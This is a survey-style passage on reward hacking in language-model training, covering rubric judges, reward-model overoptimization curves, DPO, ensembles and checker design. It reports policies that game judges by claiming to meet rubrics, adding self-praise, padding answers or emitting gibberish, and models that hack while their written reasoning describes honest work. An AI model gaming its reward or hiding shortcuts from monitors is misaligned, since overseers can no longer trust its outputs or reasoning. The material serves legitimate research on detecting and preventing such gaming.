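An answer may also influence the judge by claiming to meet the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used keyword matching to find 3,082 answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the criteria. Their average score was 0.83. When a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average fell to 0.42. Stricter instructions might lower the scores of other answers too, so the claims may not account for the whole drop.

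In ordinary training, it is hard to trace a rising score to one bias, because a judge has many and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces known biases on purpose. In its setup, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a particular irrelevant feature, such as a blessing or a comment praising the answer. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

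Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight training setups, which combined four biases with two tasks (following instructions and answering health questions). The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in the successful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
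|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy was slowest to exploit features that rarely appeared in good answers. A plausible reason is that features common in good answers get reinforced along with them, before the policy learns about the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this. The researchers suspect that in the two combinations without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover, which would fit the exposure formula.

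Self-praise was slow to appear but did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. However, a fixed bonus of 0.5 is probably larger and more consistent than most natural biases, so these onset times don't predict when an ordinary run will go wrong.

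### Criteria that the judge only half checks

Mahmoud and colleagues used judges with no planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

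Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, most of what the policy appeared to learn earned credit only because the judge was wrong. Some of the increase in the share of new credits given in error could have happened without gaming, because a judge's random errors make up a larger share once real improvement slows. But random errors wouldn't explain why the weak judge's average reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, showed a similar split. The model trained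 with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Larger policies had the same problem. When 14B and 32B models were trained with the weak judge, the share of rejected credits in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The researchers had a language model classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A better judge of this kind would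 probably leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, but they would be of the same types.

Running three expensive models throughout training costs a lot, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)], per token

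The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing around the time the panel's reward peaked, but the training reward showed no sign that training should stop.

The panel's verdicts can be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the strong judge scored 80 in both. The panel members thus agreed with the experts about as well as the strong judge did, so some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct. The rising trend under the weak judge is better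 evidence of gaming than any single percentage. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

Even strong judges can have exploitable flaws. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that reasoned before answering produced better policies than judges that didn't. But with enough training, a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1.

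### Higher scores and worse answers

A rubric can reward a worse answer even when the judge applies it correctly. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final model from the medical run with the strong judge against the model it started from. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

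| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated.

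During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers and other safety advice were especially easy to add, and the share of criteria requiring them that the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

This resembles the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimizing some qualities reduces others that compete with them. Completeness competes directly with conciseness. Accuracy suffered less directly. When the language model met more presence criteria on a given question, its answer tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger proportion of them, because it made more claims overall.

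These are correlations, and the study did not include retraining the model with differently weighted criteria. The comparison also depends on the instructions given to the judges when they worked without a rubric. They were told to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. These instructions were in effect another rubric, which penalised exactly what the training rubrics had left out. They are reasonable for medical advice, but a judge told to value coverage might have rated the trained model more favourably.

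On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, but this can't explain the smaller drop. It was the same model, trained on the original rubrics, and the judges saw no rubric when giving their ratings. The smaller drop must therefore come from the questions or the answers.

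Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half in both medicine and science. However, the log-probability gap, which measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, would not have revealed the remaining decline, because it kept improving until the end of the strong-judge runs.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Language models write most of the rubrics used in training, and they can write mistakes into the criteria. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability, so an honest answer had to explain that none could be derived. But a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks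 on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

In the main test, an attacking model read each rubric and wrote an answer to get a high score. The attack succeeded if the answer went beyond the evidence and scored at least as well as an honest one. Across 150 questions, this happened with 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the best of eleven models, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged which answers went beyond the evidence. With one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, changing only the judging model's configuration raised the attack success rate from 33.3% to as high as 75.6%.

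Qin and colleagues also tested rubrics based on a certificate for each question, which lists the claims that the evidence does and doesn't support. On a harder set of 45 questions, no attacks succeeded against these rubrics, while at least 36% succeeded against each model's own rubrics. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same certificates determined what counted as a successful attack. Still, it suggests that these questions can have sound rubrics if the rubric's author knows in advance which claims to reject.

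RubricArmor tries to discover those claims by attacking the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. If the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The system looks for such answers and repairs the rubric in a loop:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but contain a serious defect.
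2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds. The researchers tested the finished rubrics by using them to pick the better answer from pairs where it was already known. Accuracy was 77.09% with RubricArmor's rubrics, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer, accuracy fell to 71.69%. The rubric may already catch a defect that is only described, and a repair based on it can penalise good answers. The improvement required few extra criteria. On one benchmark,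 the average number per rubric rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small models, which they compared on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on one benchmark from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing rubrics raised it to 22.8%. Because the gains remained after corrections for length and formatting, the researchers regard them as indirect evidence of less gaming. They didn't measure gaming during training, and a policy may find defects that the attacker never tried. For example, an answer that gets the population of Paris wrong can still pass a new criterion about the continent.

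## How much optimization can a learned reward model take?

Unlike a rubric, a reward model doesn't list what it rewards, so a reviewer can't read it to find what is missing. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a neural network to give the preferred answers higher scores. When developers then use this network to train a language model, it scores huge numbers of answers that nobody has compared.

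### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. They should choose an answer that leads by one point 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points 88% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices people made. The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the network scores both answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer two points lower.

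A reward model is trained only on the answers in its comparison data, and it scores all others by extrapolating from whatever features helped it fit that data. The starting model usually wrote those answers, so the reward model is most reliable when optimization begins. As optimization changes the policy, more of its answers fall outside that data, where the reward model makes larger errors. Selecting for high scores then favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

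### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this effect. Tracking true quality would have taken many human judgments, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 pairs to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

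Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed one of two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the results for each proxy, and this β is not the penalty weight β in earlier formulas. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

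The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, with gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
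| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, going from 147 samples to 60,000 takes about 400 times as many samples and loses a third of the gain. If β were half as large, the peak gain would double, and reaching it would take 24 million samples.

Larger proxies had a smaller β in both cases. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so even a modest fall in β moves it to a much larger d. If α/β rises from 3 to 4, the KL divergence at the peak grows by a factor of 7.4.

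Ordinary noise in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where the policy produces answers unlike the proxy's training data. Heavy-tailed errors could also stop true quality from improving.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold score also came from a model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. If a proxy and the gold model share an error, the gold score can't be used to detect a policy exploiting that error. People might therefore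 see quality fall earlier than these curves suggest.

### How the budget depends on the number of comparisons

More comparisons also helped. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. Validation loss, which is 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. However, Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

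Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move K nats from its starting point and has learned from M comparisons, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

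where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits any policy, however good its information, because a policy that stays within K nats can't gain more than σ√(2K). The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about the rest, so the policy can't do better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of m normally distributed rewards is, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

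Once K reaches roughly log(pM), further divergence can't raise this limit on the gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about that size. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, drawing ten times as many samples also adds roughly 2.3 nats of divergence, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows much more slowly. If pM is 100, doubling the limit on the gain takes about 8 million times as much data.

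The experiments used a 70B gold model, proxies with 0.6B to 4B parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, using up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R-squared of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, because √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is hard to tell apart from log M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer with the larger proxies. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

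This is good evidence about the height of the peak but weaker evidence for the recommended budget, because the fits didn't test where the peak occurs. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the rule gives how fast the budget should grow but not how large it should be. The theorem also doesn't predict a decline. The ideal proxy in the proof is right on average about every answer, so optimizing it further would make the true reward level off. The decline occurs because real reward models overrate some answers. The experiments used no human preferences and trained no policies. They only selected or reweighted answers that had already been sampled.

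### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It relies on the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, with c as the penalty weight, that formula becomes

r(y) = c · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + c · log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, cancels. The difference then depends only on the probabilities of the two answers under the trained policy and the starting policy. Developers can therefore adjust the trained policy until the rewards implied by these probabilities fit the human choices.

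In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in policies trained this way. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat one written by a person. With weak penalties, most 6.9B runs peaked in the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

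Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a prompt with three possible answers. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between the first two answers, with each answer preferred once. If the starting policy gives all three answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely. Probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% satisfy this, but so do 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss doesn't constrain the third answer, because no comparison includes it. Reinforcement learning would sample that answer as it became common, so the KL penalty would count against it, but ordinary DPO never samples from the policy during training.

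### Judges that write a verdict

Some newer reward models are language models that compare two answers and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, to compare short stories. Their gold model, a 32B judge trained on Reddit votes, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. They rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

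At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that only gave an answer. But in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings. In one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. An earlier version of the 4B reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

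It isn't clear that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different judge compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the answer-only runs in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of these settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line. The gold model compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not detect the repetition.

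Size still mattered in these experiments. With a 4B policy, the best results came from the 14B answer-only judge, the largest they tried.

Benchmark accuracy seems a poor guide to how much optimization a judge can take. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three standard benchmarks differed by no more than 0.6 points, and used each to train an 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

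Some runs show no clear decline. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found the usual rise and fall when an ordinary reward model scored answers to prompts like those in its training data. On less familiar prompts, it found no clear decline with a reward model based on Mistral-7B, though the run may have ended before one began.

### Penalties and ensembles

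Of the remedies researchers have tested, ensembles come closest to removing the decline. KL penalties mostly stop training before the decline begins, and better training data for the reward model delays it.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence; it only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also prevent much of the gain. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty with an answer-only judge, the peak gold rating was below 400 with the strongest penalty and above 1,100 with the weakest. Stopping early avoids this loss only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked, which requires a measure that isn't part of the optimization.

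An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four of the models give an exploit 3 points and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give an honest answer 3.5. The exploit then ranks higher by the mean, 4 to 3.5, but the honest answer ranks higher by the lowest score, 3.5 to 3.

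| Combined score | Exploit | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Lowest | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The mean favours the exploit because one model badly overrates it. The other two methods favour the honest answer.

The results mostly followed this pattern. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, the gold score still declined with the mean but not with either of the other methods. Those two methods also beat a single reward model, by up to about 75%. Their gold scores could still start to decline beyond 12,500 samples.

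In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these methods removed it over 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a weight of 0.2 and lowered quality a lot. The largest reward models in these tests had 1.3B parameters, so the same small penalty may not be enough for current ones.

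An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members share, and models that learn from the same comparisons will probably share any bias in them, such as a preference for confident answers. Disagreement between members is also a noisy signal. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.70 on answers designed to fool one of the models, but only −0.05 on ordinary answers. Penalising disagreement therefore helps against strange answers but mostly adds noise on ordinary ones.

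### Adversarial examples and new comparisons

Bukharin and colleagues used this disagreement to find a reward model's errors before training a policy on it. They trained an attacking language model to write answers that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, with 27B, 70B and 340B parameters. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

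The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an attack as the worse answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking. This moves the peak later but doesn't show that the decline is gone, since another kind of attack might still succeed.

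Ordinary training found these errors much less often. In a test with a 70B gold model, researchers optimized a policy against the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The policy's answers exploited errors in the proxy on 7.6% of test prompts, compared with 100% for the attacking model. A training run without obvious hacking is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has few exploitable errors.

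Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, so that those answers are no longer unfamiliar to it. Gao and colleagues extended their curve for reinforcement learning to k rounds of this, each covering an equal share of the distance:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

By this formula, the peak is k times as far from the starting policy, and the gain there is k times as large. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

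*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a 7B gold model in place of human labellers. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

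These results don't show the steady growth the formula predicts, but they don't test it directly, because the distances don't add up when the policy is restarted. Continuing from the previous policy is closer to what the formula describes, and it did much worse. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even with a retrained reward model. The formula describes short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran each one for 6,000 steps, long enough to pass the peak. A developer who wants to keep training the same policy should therefore probably collect new comparisons before the policy's quality starts to fall.

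## Which design features make a target harder to game?

Most comparisons between forms of specification involve several differences at once. A medical rubric and a Lean theorem, for example, differ in task, checker and optimizer, so comparing their records can't show which feature makes a target harder to game. A few experiments provide better evidence by changing one feature and keeping the task and training method nearly the same.

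### Rules or a trained model as checker

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with different checkers. One checker was a program that used hand-written rules to decide whether an answer matched the stored one. The others added a language model that reviewed only the answers these rules had rejected, so it could turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse.

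More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 45° when the stored answer was π/4. Huang and colleagues report that rules reject 14% of correct answers on average. That figure matches the simplest of the three rule programs they tested, and the program they used in training rejected fewer. The table gives that program's errors on ordinary answers to problems from the training dataset, and the best average score that each trained model reached on six benchmarks.

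| Checker | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct answers rejected | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.5% | 6.5% | 55.0 |
| Rules and a general 1.5B model | 1.4% | 3.2% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned as a checker | 1.7% | 2.7% | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned checker looked like a good choice before training because it rejected the fewest correct answers. But after about 450 steps, or roughly 3.7 million graded answers, the reward it gave surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, like an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text. In the other two runs, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. The checker's 1.7% error rate did not predict this failure because it was measured on ordinary answers, and models rarely answer a mathematics problem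 with a brace until they are rewarded for it.

It is less clear that fine-tuning caused the weakness. When the researchers tested both language models directly, the general one accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, while the fine-tuned one accepted them 29.5% and 10.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the general model. But the same policy exploited similar faults in the fine-tuned model, so the general model may have avoided exploitation by chance in its one run. The fine-tuned model's failure was not due to chance, because policies exploited it on two other datasets as well. But the models differed in more than fine-tuning, since only the fine-tuned one received the original question.

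The science dataset gives the best measure of how much false rejections hurt training. The rules rejected 53% of its correct answers, yet training with them still raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 36.4 to 41.4. Training with the fine-tuned checker left the score at 35.9. A false acceptance rewards an error that the policy can learn to repeat, whereas a false rejection withholds reward from a correct answer. The rules still limited the improvement, since a different trained checker raised the score to 45.0.

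A trained checker can also hold up well. xVerify, a model that gives its verdict without writing reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of six kinds of attack. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. A version of xVerify with 0.5B parameters resisted the attacks too, so size doesn't explain the result. But xVerify also had different training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the reasoning.

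### What the checker observes

An optimizer can change what it writes more cheaply than it can change what its program does. *The Verification Horizon* tests whether this matters for agents that build web pages. Two of its judges worked from source code and fixed screenshots. A third, the interactive judge, worked in three stages:

1. A model reads the task and the structure of the page, then lists actions to try, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
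2. A browser carries out the actions and records what happens.
3. A judge scores the recording against a checklist.

Under the static judges, the agents wrote longer and longer style sheets and scripts, which raised their scores. Under the interactive judge, their length stayed stable and the test scores were higher. Extra code can make a page look more complete to someone reading it, but it doesn't fix a button that does nothing when the browser clicks on it.

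The interactive judge also received the source code, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding observed behaviour but doesn't test a judge that has no access to the agent's text. The interactive judge's checklist separated critical requirements from details, which may also have helped.

In the Qwen Team's earlier tests, a static judge's rankings of eight models correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties probably account for some of the disagreement, since guessing between two outcomes would be right about half the time. Training depends on differences between individual answers to the same prompt, so agreement on model rankings is weak evidence that a judge will make a good reward.

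A model's written reasoning is also evidence that the optimizer produces. Developers read it because models often discuss a shortcut before taking it. If the reward penalises that discussion, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and a developer who reads only the reasoning can't tell which it did.

Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward is hard in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function. The same error affected two other models, and nobody noticed it for a long time.

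A model's reasoning can also become misleading when no penalty targets it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. The penalty may have kept their wording close to that of the starting model, which had little reason to write about hacking. A monitor that checks commands and edits, like the Qwen Team's, doesn't depend on the model's stated reasoning.

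### Adding up criteria or grouping them

Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training could raise scores while making answers worse, and traced this largely to qualities that the rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that the damage comes from adding up the scores for each criterion. Under a weighted sum, an answer that handles the key decision badly can make up the lost points by meeting easy, less important criteria. In one answer from a model trained this way, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

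The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely causes. A group earns its full weight only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Suppose a group contains three criteria worth one point each. One is a clear emergency referral, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and the other two are easy ones that it meets half the time. If these chances are independent, the expected reward is

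- scored separately: 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2
- scored as a group: 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

Raising any one of these chances by 50 percentage points adds 0.5 to the separate score, so the model may as well work on the easy ones. The same increase adds 0.375 to the grouped score if it is in the chance of the referral, and 0.15 if it is in the chance of an easy criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each kind of reward, using the same medical prompts. They then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score used detailed criteria for each question, like those in training. The appropriateness score used separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral was clear or buried in text.

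| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

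In the cleanest comparison, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that had been lost by adding them up. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. These changes added another 1.9 points, less than the variation between runs.

However, a target may not have to be all-or-nothing. Letting the judge give each group partial credit worked about as well, and so did asking it to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. In all these versions, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

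A test on 300 answers from the untrained model helps explain why. The researchers edited the answers and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the sum but lowered it by 0.3 when the criteria were grouped. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 with grouping, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Grouping therefore seems to have helped mainly by removing the reward for superficial additions. It did little to protect the essential advice, perhaps because many groups were already failing for other reasons and had no credit left to lose.

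Length wasn't the main cause either. Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. But ProRubric doesn't remove the incentive to add material, because its reward still sums the groups. Its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Every trained model in the table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum produced 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. ProRubric's model met both, but used 5,277 characters.

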